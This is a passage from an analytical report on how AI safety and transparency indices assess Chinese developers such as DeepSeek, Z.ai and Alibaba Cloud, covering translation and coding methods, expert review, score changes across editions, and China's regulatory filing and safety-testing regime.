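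These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. To estimate how often errors change a score in the comparison, a team can have a bilingual reader check a random sample of the passages it used and count how many scores change. If the reader checks 60 passages and no score changes, the true rate is probably below 5%, because at a rate of 5% a sample of 60 would contain no such errors only about 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). A translation tool's general accuracy rating would not give this rate, because a clumsy translation may leave every score unchanged while one wrong noun in a title can add a point.

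### Coding what a document does

Putting the translation beside the original passage in the search record is the simplest protection against translation errors. For Z.ai's filing page, the record would contain 模型备案, the translation "model filing" and a note that the page lists generative AI services for which the company has completed the procedure. Another coder could then question the translation without finding the page again.

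The coder should next record the document's function, ignoring its title. For a possible safety framework, the main questions are who has to act (the company or its customers), which risks the document names, what tests the company promises to run, and what happens if a model fails them. The table applies both definitions to three documents, using the descriptions in Zhipu AI's documentation.

| Document | Function | Wider definition (Agent Index) | Narrower definition (Safety Index) |
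|---|---|---|---|
| 自律性原则声明 (statement of self-regulatory principles) | States the company's general aims | Qualifies | No sign that it qualifies |
| 内容安全 (content moderation) | Explains how the platform reviews content | Doubtful | No sign that it qualifies |
| 安全与风险提示 (safety and risk notice) | Advises customers on risks when they build on the models | Doubtful | No sign that it qualifies |

The Agent Index did not list the third document, although it is the only one of the three described as giving guidance on specific problems (robustness and fairness). But the document is written for customers, so it would be weak evidence of how Z.ai tests its own models.

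Titles and opening sentences can also make a general ethics statement look like a safety framework. The description of Z.ai's principles begins with 以增进人类共同福祉为目标 ("with the aim of promoting the common well-being of humanity"), a phrase that appears word for word in the government's Global AI Governance Initiative. The phrase is standard policy language in China and contains no information about how Z.ai handles a dangerous model. A coder trying to correct for missed Chinese sources may be tempted to give credit for such a statement, which would be unfair to any Western company that received no credit for a similar statement of values.

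Two people should code each document without seeing each other's answers. Scorers for the Transparency Index worked this way and disagreed on about a tenth of the items. For the Agent Index, a colleague reviewed each finished entry, and the team found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%). The tasks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a reviewer who sees a colleague's answer first may be inclined to accept it.

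Two coders can agree on most documents but disagree about the few that matter. Suppose they classify 40 Chinese documents, and each marks four as safety frameworks, but they agree on only two of these. They agree on 36 of the 40 documents, or 90%, but on only two of the six that at least one of them marked as a framework. Cohen's kappa shows this disagreement more clearly because it corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both coders had marked 10% of the documents at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% of them, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

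Teams should report coder agreement separately for Chinese documents and for indicators that depend on a disputed word. When two coders disagree, they should first check whether they have read the Chinese differently. If they agree on the Chinese, the team should clarify the indicator's definition and then recheck the Western companies against it too.

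## What local experts and the companies themselves add

A team can search in Chinese, translate carefully and still not know how much it has missed. Local experts can help because they know which companies matter, where those companies publish and what regulators expect of them. Company staff know which documents exist, including ones no outsider has seen. All three indices asked companies for information or corrections, and two also brought in experts on China.

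### Chinese expertise in the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues asked two experts on the Chinese industry which products to include, because their own search could have had linguistic blind spots. Their co-author Yawen Duan of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, led the annotation of the Chinese products. Two native speakers then reviewed the index's coverage of safety frameworks, including any that companies had published only in Mandarin. Staufer and colleagues also thank Xudong Pan for helping verify the research on Chinese agents and suggesting further sources.

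The paper does not name the two experts or the two native speakers, so the same two or three people may have filled all these roles. That would weaken the check, because someone who helped write the entries could overlook the same document again when reviewing them. The paper also does not report which products or documents the experts added, so readers cannot measure their contribution.

After all this work, four of the five Chinese products still had no safety framework in the index. An empty result from a native speaker who knows the industry is much stronger evidence than an empty result from an English search. Let p be the chance, before anyone searches, that a company has published a framework, and r the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance that a framework exists is:

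p × (1 − r) ÷ (p × (1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a Chinese company has a framework. If an English search would find only 30% of such frameworks, an empty result lowers that chance to 41%. If a local expert would find 90% of them, an empty result lowers it to 9%. These rates are invented, but they show why the review was worth doing and why it was not conclusive. If each of four companies still had a 9% chance of having a framework that the reviewers missed, the chance that at least one did would be about one in three.

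A figure caption in the paper nevertheless states that Chinese companies other than Z.ai "do not publish" such frameworks, though "none found" would have been better wording.

### A Beijing reviewer and a briefing on regulation

None of the six experts who graded the companies for the July 2025 Safety Index worked in China. The Future of Life Institute admitted in that edition that its method was "rather Western-centric" and that language barriers might have affected its assessment of sources in other languages.

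Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined the panel for the next edition, in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute also gave every reviewer a new section on how Chinese laws, standards and policy guidance affect what companies do and disclose, with a summary for each of the six domains. It described this section as a direct response to the limitations of the July 2025 edition. Both Zeng and the section remained in the July 2026 edition.

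The institute did not tell reviewers how much weight to give this background. It said it was not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards not yet in force, which are common in China.

The briefing did not always favor the Chinese companies. For example, according to the summary for risk assessment, no binding national rules dealt explicitly with the risks of the most advanced models. If a company reported no testing for those risks, a reviewer therefore could not assume that the law had required it to test anyway.

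A briefing like this helps reviewers interpret the evidence, but it does not supply missing company documents. The institute says it applied consistent search protocols to all companies, but its description of how it collected evidence does not mention searching in Chinese.

### The Chinese grades over three editions

The table shows how the overall scores changed, and whether each company returned the institute's survey.

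| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (replied) | 1.12 (replied) | 0.88 (replied) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (no reply) | 1.02 (no reply) | 0.47 (no reply) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 (no reply) | 0.87 (no reply) |
| Anthropic | 2.64 (no reply) | 2.67 (replied) | 2.66 (replied) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (replied) | 2.31 (replied) | 2.28 (replied) |
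| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (no reply) | 2.08 (replied) | 2.01 (replied) |
| Meta | 1.06 (no reply) | 1.10 (no reply) | 1.32 (replied) |
| xAI | 1.23 (replied) | 1.17 (replied) | 0.65 (no reply) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (no reply) |

Z.ai and DeepSeek both received an F in July 2025 and a D in December. Z.ai gained 0.50 points and DeepSeek 0.65, more than any Western company. The two Chinese companies gained 0.58 on average and the five Western ones 0.11, a difference of about 0.47. It is tempting to credit the briefing and the new reviewer with that difference, but a good deal else changed between the two editions:

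- The panel grew from six reviewers to eight. Besides Zeng, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison joined.
- The institute dropped two indicators and added four. One that it dropped was a Cisco test of how well models resist automated jailbreaking (attempts to get around their safeguards). In July the institute had told DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability". Three of the new indicators cover voluntary commitments, including the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu had signed.
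- The cutoff for evidence moved from June 24 to November 8, and there was new conduct to assess. The institute credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, and noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about severe risks.
- Anthropic and Google DeepMind returned the survey, which they had not done in July. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai replied both times and DeepSeek neither time, so a change in participation cannot explain why their scores rose.

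Zeng's grades alone are also unlikely to explain the rise. A new reviewer who grades a company d points above the average of the others raises its average by d ÷ k, where k is the total number of reviewers. If all eight reviewers had graded every domain, Zeng would have had to grade Z.ai four points above the others' average to raise its score by 0.50. The gap would have to be 5.2 points to raise DeepSeek's score by 0.65, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 4.3. But not every reviewer graded every domain, and the minimum was three per domain. With three reviewers, the gaps would be 1.5 and almost two points, which is still a large disagreement to sustain across all six domains.

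The grades for individual domains give a better idea of what the briefing may have done. At least half of DeepSeek's gain came from risk assessment, where its score rose from 0 to 1.00, and information sharing, where its grade rose from an F to a C-. The briefing gave reviewers little reason to raise the risk assessment grade, since it stated that there were no binding rules. It more plausibly influenced the grade for information sharing, where reviewers acknowledged that Chinese companies must report incidents to the authorities and praised DeepSeek's contribution to national standards. In the current harms domain, reviewers also gave Chinese companies credit for following mandatory rules on labeling AI-generated content.

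The scores then fell, although the briefing was still included. By July 2026, DeepSeek had lost 0.55 points and was back to an F, while Z.ai had lost 0.24 and Alibaba Cloud 0.11. Z.ai and DeepSeek both dropped to an F in risk assessment, although the briefing's summary for that domain still began with the same statement about the lack of binding rules. Other parts of the assessment had changed again. Two reviewers had left and Robert Trager of Oxford had joined, the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the evidence was seven months newer. xAI's score fell by almost as much as DeepSeek's, which a change in the treatment of China can't explain.

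Over the full year, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.18 points on average, and the five Western companies gained 0.03. Changes specific to the Chinese companies therefore had a net effect of about 0.15 points, roughly a third of what the December edition alone would suggest.

The reviewers' comments show that the regulatory context earned Chinese companies some credit. The Future of Life Institute applied its July 2026 remark about the regulatory basis of Z.ai's rating to DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as well. The companies' grades might have been even lower without the briefing, but readers cannot tell how much lower from the three editions because the institute never graded the same evidence with and without it.

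That test would be easy to run. Reviewers could grade the Chinese companies before and after reading the briefing, and the institute could publish the average change without revealing individual grades. Comparing each reviewer's two sets of grades would work better than splitting the panel into two groups, because with only seven reviewers, differences between them could easily hide the effect.

### Requests for reports and corrections

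The companies can correct mistakes that no expert would notice, if they reply. In April 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 developers to write their own reports for the 2025 Transparency Index. Seven of the 18 developers from outside China did so, but none of the five Chinese developers did (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Baidu and 01.AI).

This apparent difference is based on small numbers. If seven of the 23 companies had been chosen at random to submit reports, there would have been about a 13% chance that none of the five Chinese companies was among them. The seven companies that did submit reports had also all taken part the year before, while the index had never covered a Chinese company. No newcomer from any country submitted a report.

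The team later sent draft scores to all 13 companies it had decided to score, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their information on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points.

In describing this step, Wan and colleagues do not say whether Alibaba or DeepSeek replied. The average gain of 9.71 points seems to cover only seven companies, presumably the seven that wrote their own reports. The total gain must be a whole number of points, and among groups of up to 13 companies, only a group of seven can produce that average, with a total of 68 points. Alibaba and DeepSeek may have replied without being included in the average, but there is no sign that either gained any points.

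If that reading is right, the corrections explain much of the gap between American and Chinese companies. Five of the eight American companies behind the average of 36.5 (which excludes IBM) wrote their own reports. Excluding AI21, which gained 19 points, the six companies that wrote reports gained 49 points in total, or about eight each. Subtracting that gain from each of the five lowers the American average to about 31.4 and cuts its lead over the Chinese average of 29 from 7.5 points to about 2.4. This assumes that IBM gained about as much as the others and that companies without reports gained nothing.

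So perhaps two-thirds of that gap comes from a stage in which the Chinese companies apparently gained nothing, and missed documents can explain less of it. Language could still be part of the reason they were absent. The team does not mention a Chinese version of the requests in its account of the process, and one week is a short deadline for a first reply if a company has to translate 100 indicators, consult several departments and get legal approval for an answer in English.

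Adding 9.71 points to Alibaba's and DeepSeek's scores would be the wrong way to make up for this. Companies with more to correct have more reason to reply, so the gains of those that replied are a poor guide to the rest. Contact can also lead companies to publish new information. In the 2024 edition, companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of the increase in a score after contact may therefore come from the company becoming more open, rather than from the team finding information it had missed.

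The Agent Index had less success getting companies to respond. Only 23% did, and just four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues kept the correspondence confidential, so readers cannot tell whether any of the four was Chinese. The response was better in 2024, which the team attributes to the academic groups in that edition.

### Who answers the Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute has had more replies to its survey, which had 34 questions in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Across the three editions, Western companies answered 10 of 16 requests and Chinese companies answered three of eight. All three Chinese replies came from Z.ai, so the figures reflect the habits of three companies and are weak evidence about China as a whole. Western companies have been inconsistent as well. In July 2026, Meta replied for the first time in the three editions, while xAI stopped replying.

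Replying to the survey can raise a company's grade because it lets the company describe unpublished policies. In December 2025, Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy, but the details in its survey answers earned it the best assessment of any company for governance quality. A Chinese company with a similar internal policy would have received no credit for it unless it had answered the survey.

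Completing the survey does not guarantee a good result, though. In July 2026, Z.ai scored 0.88 with a completed survey and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 without one. The survey lets a company describe what it does, and Z.ai evidently had too little to report to score well.

Index teams could make it easier for Chinese companies to respond by sending questions and accepting answers in Chinese, and by allowing several weeks for a reply. They could also start by asking a company only to check a list of the pages the team has found and add links to any that are missing. An employee could probably do that without approval from the legal department, and the team could verify every link.

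### Few experts, with ties

Both the Agent Index and the Safety Index depend on a few people for their information about China. An expert who knows Alibaba well may know little about MiniMax, and someone who follows regulation may never have read a company's terms of service. Adding a second expert helps most if the two have different contacts and work separately.

People with good local knowledge also tend to have ties to the companies or the state. The December 2025 edition lists Zeng as a member of a national committee on AI governance. Such a position gives a reviewer a close view of how the rules work, but it could make it more awkward to criticize Chinese companies or policy. There is no evidence that it affected any grade, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Western reviewers have ties too. David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK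 AI Security Institute, and Trager regularly advises governments and industry leaders.

Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few experts, so disclosure and a second opinion are more practical. The Transparency Index uses both. One of its lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job in October 2025 at Google, which the index scores. The paper discloses this, explains that the scores were final before he started, and names the colleague who independently reviewed his contributions.

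The Safety Index cannot offer readers the same reassurance while individual grades are confidential, because publishing a company's average with and without one named reviewer would let anyone calculate that reviewer's grade. But the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without names. If the Chinese companies' grades ranged widely, readers would know that the result depended heavily on who was on the panel.

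### Claims that outsiders cannot check

An expert may know from a private conversation that a company has an internal safety policy. The Agent Index uses only public information for its entries, so it could not credit the company for that policy, and the expert might not be free to mention it at all. The knowledge can still help the team decide where to search again or what to ask the company, and it can keep an annotator from writing "None" where "None found" is correct. It should not earn the company a point, because no reader could check the evidence.

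Survey answers have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute publishes them, so readers can see what a company claims, but the institute cannot verify the claims and has to assume that they are true. For example, in December 2025 the institute reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, and reviewers welcomed this. Seven months later Z.ai still received an F for existential safety, and reviewers saw little evidence that it was engaging with the subject. Z.ai may have been working on the plan all that time, but an outsider cannot know. The same would be true of an unpublished plan at an American company.

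A team can handle such claims by separately recording what the company has published, what it says privately or in a survey, and what someone independent has confirmed. The Transparency Index would count only the first. The Safety Index could count all three, but unconfirmed claims should carry less weight.

### Whether context can excuse silence

One can reasonably object to marking Chinese companies down for silence at all. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that its index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which it described as far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulated generative AI, so companies there had less reason to make voluntary promises. The United States and the United Kingdom, where the other companies in that edition were based, had no comparable rules.

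The objection has some force against an index of conduct. If the law requires every company to label AI-generated content, a company that does so deserves credit whether or not it has published a labeling policy, and the reviewers were right to take this into account. The objection has much less force against the Transparency Index, because a company that discloses nothing is not transparent, even if regulation may explain why.

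Even for conduct, national rules are an excuse only where they apply, and the institute's own briefing found no binding national rules on the most severe risks. The institute's 2026 report criticized Chinese companies for leaving such risks entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity". Z.ai works under the same national rules as DeepSeek and has answered three surveys in a row, so neither the law nor the business culture prevents a company from answering.

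The contrast with the West has also weakened. By July 2026 the institute was giving reviewers background on laws in California, New York and Illinois as well as on the EU's code of practice. If regulation excuses a Chinese company from publishing its own policies, it should increasingly excuse American and European companies too. A fairer approach is to credit any company with meeting a legal duty when there is evidence that it has, though for Chinese companies much of that evidence goes to regulators.

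## What Chinese developers report to regulators, and what becomes public

A company that launches a public chatbot in China gives the authorities its safety test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account for trying the model without the usual filters. The public sees little more than an entry on a government list. An index that relies on public documents therefore misses most of this material, even if its researchers read Chinese fluently.

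China has no general AI law, although its main planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up work on one, according to the Chinese-language monthly of the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). Several overlapping sets of rules cover chatbots instead. The law firm Han Kun (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A full overview of China's AI regulations"), traces them from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 rules on AI that imitates human personality. The table shows the main steps for an ordinary chatbot.

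| Step | What the company submits | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Self-assessment of the algorithm's safety, details of who is responsible for it, text for publication | Cyberspace Administration, through an online system | Filing number and a short description |
| Generative AI service filing | Safety assessment report, test questions, blocked keywords, training data information, test accounts | Provincial office, then the national one | An entry on a list, with a number |
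| Tests under the national standard | Results, as part of the safety assessment | The same offices | No results, but some facts about the service on its own website |
| Content labeling | Material on how the labels work | The same offices, and app stores | The labels themselves, and rules in the user agreement |
| Incident reporting | A report on each serious cybersecurity incident | Usually the provincial office | Normally nothing |

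### Two filings for one chatbot

The algorithm filing (bei'an) came first, in March 2022. Article 24 of the recommendation rules, which ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes in Chinese and English, requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people to file within ten working days of launch. This category is broad enough to include most public chatbots. Providers must submit their name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text they propose to make public.

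Han Kun (2023) explains that the rules on synthetic content apply both to the company that runs a service and to the one that supplies the underlying model or algorithm. A developer must therefore make this filing even when another company runs the app, so Z.ai, for example, may appear in the registry because of a product that another company sells.

The second filing covers the generative AI service as a whole and is much more demanding. A guide on the Guangzhou city government's website, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* ("Guide to algorithm filing and to the filing and registration of large models"), sets out the procedure:

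1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and gets a form.
2. It carries out its own assessment and prepares the documents and test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again.
4. The national office reviews the documents again and does its own technical review.
5. If the service passes, the company gets a filing number. If not, it has to start over.

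The documents that Chinese developers submit to regulators include the safety assessment report, the rules for annotating training data, the blocked keywords and the test questions. Developers also supply one account with their additional content filters and one without them, so officials can see what the model produces on its own. They also submit the service agreement and privacy policy, which users can normally read.

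An app that only calls a model whose filing is complete goes through a lighter procedure called registration, which does not require a safety assessment report. A registration number is therefore not evidence that the app's maker tested a model.

These procedures can change without a new law. According to the Guangzhou guide, the Interim Measures for generative AI services require a safety assessment and an algorithm filing. The detailed service filing developed largely through administrative practice, and ChinaTalk heard repeatedly that the procedures were "poorly formalized and constantly changing". Other provinces may ask for somewhat different documents.

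The Interim Measures (2023) do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption matters for severe risks because a developer could train a very capable model and use it internally for months before it had to file anything under these rules.

### What a registry entry contains

According to the Guangzhou guide, the published part of an algorithm filing contains a number and descriptions of the algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, where the company uses it and what it is for. The company drafts these descriptions itself. Once the filing is complete, the company must display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

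These fields can confirm that a company filed a text-generating algorithm for a chatbot. They do not include the size of the training data, test scores, the number of failed attempts or the severe risks the company considered. The 2025 Transparency Index scores developers on details such as energy use and evaluation results, so a typical entry would earn few of its 100 points, if any.

The list of generative AI services gives even less detail, but it is useful for counting them. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed filing and 435 applications had completed registration by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 more filings and 46 more registrations in January and February 2026. Digital Policy Alert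 also reports another 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April. If the authorities removed none, the totals at the end of April were 868 filed services and 530 registered applications.

A dataset described in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* draws on these lists to track who is building public AI models in China, what they are building, where and when. An index team could use it to find developers that an English search would miss, though it would help much less with scoring them.

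Readers can learn more about the regulatory system from the registry's forms than from its entries. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) uses the registry's user manual to work out how Beijing was approaching algorithms. A manual or guide shows which questions officials ask every company, but not how any one company answered.

Enforcement figures have the same limitation. Merits & Tree reports that the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses in AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. These totals show that the authorities act, but they do not allow a comparison of individual developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

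### What the safety tests measure

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025, describes the tests behind the safety assessment. The letter T marks it as a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one, but its introduction states that it supports the filing process. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) gives the full text in English. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

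| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to physical or mental health |
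| Unsuitability for sensitive uses | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

The standard's suggested method starts with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random and check the answers by hand, then do the same with automatic tools. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all the listed risks. This pass mark applies to the model's output before any filter alters it.

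A separate test covers refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a model cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

The standard also bars a company from collecting training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. The company must also check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behavior, and monitor the running service for attacks.

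These requirements are specific, and easier to measure than anything in several Western frameworks. But the pass marks apply to averages over many subjects, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one of them. The question bank needs only 50 questions on terrorism and extremism. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those, and a model that failed all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points, when it can lose ten and still pass.

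The refusal test is stricter but leaves a similar gap. If the bank has 500 questions, 20 of them on terrorism, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of those. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would have a refusal rate of 96%, which still meets the written threshold. Officials who test the service themselves would probably notice such a model.

The list of 31 risks doesn't mention the development of biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control, which are the central dangers in Western safety frameworks. Some companies probably include a few questions about making weapons, which could come under terrorism, harm to health or the catch-all for content prohibited by law. But the test checks whether an answer is acceptable, while an evaluation of dangerous capabilities tries to measure how much a model could help a determined person cause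 harm, sometimes by comparing people who have access to it with people who don't.

In September 2025, China's standards committee TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework is guidance and does not require developers to test for these risks, report results or publish a plan. The national standard dates from April 2025, before version 2.0 was published, so a later revision could bring it closer to the framework.

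It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the existing tests, and outsiders cannot find out without published results. In its introduction, CSET doubts that the more demanding measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

Chatbots designed for companionship must also comply with the Measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect in July 2026 according to Merits & Tree. The December 2025 draft covered products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The Measures extend Chinese oversight to emotional dependence, but again not to the severe risks in Western frameworks.

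### Labels, and the rule behind DeepSeek's statement

Labeling is the only step whose results anyone can check. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a label that users can notice. The provider must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Users may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

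The company explains its labeling methods in the user agreement and submits material on them when it files its algorithm or undergoes a safety assessment. The accompanying technical standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. An index team could test compliance without company documents by generating a few files and reading their metadata.

The labeling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. Linklaters' *China* names DeepSeek, Tencent and Douyin among the companies that responded that week. DeepSeek's notice forbade users to remove or forge the labels. According to Gizmochina's *DeepSeek now slaps AI labels on all content* (2025), the company released this notice together with its statement on how its models work and how it trains them.

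The labeling rules evidently prompted the announcement, but none of their 14 articles calls for a company to describe its training methods. The statement's contents more closely match the transparency section of the national standard, which tells providers to disclose to users the service's limitations, summary information on its models and algorithms, and what personal information it collects and why.

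DeepSeek's statement follows this list closely. It describes training and inference, warns about false answers and refers readers to the privacy policy for details on personal information. The English version's web address, as Stanford CRFM cites it, also seems to label the document a disclosure of models and algorithms. The standard was not yet in force, but DeepSeek helped draft it and would have known its requirements. The 2022 recommendation rules also require providers to explain the basic logic of their algorithms. So DeepSeek probably timed the statement to the labeling deadline and wrote much of it to meet these disclosure requirements.

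In the statement, which it published because of a Chinese rule, DeepSeek says that it builds special safety data to align its models with human values, a measure the standard recommends. It does not give the share of answers that passed the 90% test.

### Incident reports

A chatbot provider may have to report an incident under more than one rule. The Interim Measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and inform the authorities. The national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 1, 2025, cover events such as attacks, system failures and data leaks. Most companies must report a serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must report one within an hour.

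Neither rule requires the company to publish its report. If personal data leaks, a separate privacy law normally requires the company to tell the people affected, so some incidents become known. If a model gave a user real help with a weapon, that would not clearly meet the definition of a cybersecurity incident unless it also damaged a network or its data. The company might still have to report the answer as illegal content.

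An index team can therefore learn very little about a Chinese developer from an empty "incidents" page. The company may have had no incidents, or it may have reported them all on time to a regulator that does not publish the reports.

### Western duties to publish

American state laws on the most advanced models put more weight on publication. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

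New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. These laws still keep some information from the public. California lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, and incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests. The American and Chinese systems are therefore more similar on incident reporting than they appear.

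The European Union falls somewhere in between. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sends its full framework and its reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office. The company publishes summaries of these documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act itself requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. This includes Chinese developers, even those that release open weights.

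| | China | California | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer publish a framework for severe risks? | No | Yes, if it is above the thresholds | Only a summary, and only where needed |
| Does an authority see unpublished safety documents? | Yes, before launch | Some, including summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, for companies that sign the safety chapter |
| Does a public chatbot need approval to launch? | Yes, in practice | No | No |
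| Do incident reports become public? | Normally not | Not individually | Normally not |

Western laws reach Chinese developers only in some cases. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is six operations per parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3, counting only its active parameters, that gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the computation that California sets as its threshold, and a third of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks and applies stricter safety duties. V3 would not have obliged DeepSeek to publish a framework in either place, though the company's later models may have used more computation.

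Part of the gap in published frameworks comes from differences in law. The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. No Chinese company faced a comparable deadline at home.

Law cannot explain how the gap began, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, all before California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Mistral also does not fit a purely legal explanation well. It is based in the EU, yet the institute gave it an F for safety frameworks and told it to publish one, so European law evidently had not produced the document the reviewers wanted.

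If a framework raised DeepSeek's grade from an F to a C-, the grade Meta received, its overall score in the Safety Index would rise by at most 0.28 points, enough to pass xAI but not Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### Can regulation take the place of publication?

The Safety Index suggested in 2025 that regulation gives Chinese companies less reason to make voluntary promises, and there is a good case for this. A Chinese official with a test account for the unfiltered model can learn things that a policy document would not show, and can refuse to let the service launch. California's law gives the state no such power, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

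Published promises have also proved easy to change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. A Chinese developer could fairly argue that mandatory pre-launch tests protect the public better than frameworks that developers can rewrite themselves.

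That reply works for the risks that the test covers. But the institute's charge of "complete passivity" concerned only the existential risks of highly advanced AI. The charge is persuasive for those risks, because the filing tests contain nothing designed to measure them and the Interim Measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

The companies have some excuse for their silence. If officials are likely to write rules on severe risks soon, a company may prefer to wait rather than commit publicly to thresholds that turn out to conflict with them. It might also worry that announcing dangerous capabilities would attract the authorities' attention. Either motive would explain why a cautious company stays silent, but neither would explain a failure to test privately, and an outsider cannot tell whether a silent company has run the tests.

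People outside China have another reason to want published evidence, because they can download a Chinese model's weights and run it without the company's filters, keyword lists or staff. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's unfiltered output, so a downloaded model keeps some of the protection. But anyone who retrains the model can weaken that protection, and foreign users cannot look up how well the original model did on the test.

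Chinese companies' behavior suggests that regulation can produce disclosure as well as replace it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and 01.AI helped draft the national standard, but none of them wrote a report for the 2025 Transparency Index. DeepSeek explained its training methods to users when Chinese rules called for it. These companies seem willing to put work into transparency when their own regulators ask for it, but much less when researchers abroad do.

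For an index of company conduct, a filing number is reasonable evidence that a company met the authorities' requirements on prohibited content, but it is not evidence about risks from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Index teams could still make more use of the filing system. Every developer with a completed service filing should have a safety assessment report (安全评估报告), so a team can ask for that document by name instead of asking whether one exists. Releasing the keywords and test questions would help people get around the filters and could be politically awkward, so a company could more easily publish its pass rates for each of the 31 risks and say whether it also tested for anything more severe.

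## Differences in voluntary disclosure after Chinese sources are read

Most of what Chinese developers file stays with the authorities, so outsiders must still judge them mainly by what they choose to publish. The Transparency Index and the Agent Index both had Chinese speakers check Chinese material, and the gaps that remain in their results vary widely by subject. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish about as much as comparable Western companies on how their models work and what users may do with them. They publish less about how people use their models and how they handle problems after release. On disclosure of safety testing, Alibaba is well behind, while DeepSeek is about level with Meta and Mistral.

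### Points by subject

Wan and colleagues give each company's score on 15 subjects as a percentage. The table shows these scores in points, with scores for the remaining subjects worked out from the companies' totals and individual reports. Meta is a useful comparison because its flagship model also has open weights, and Mistral because it is the only company from the European Union.

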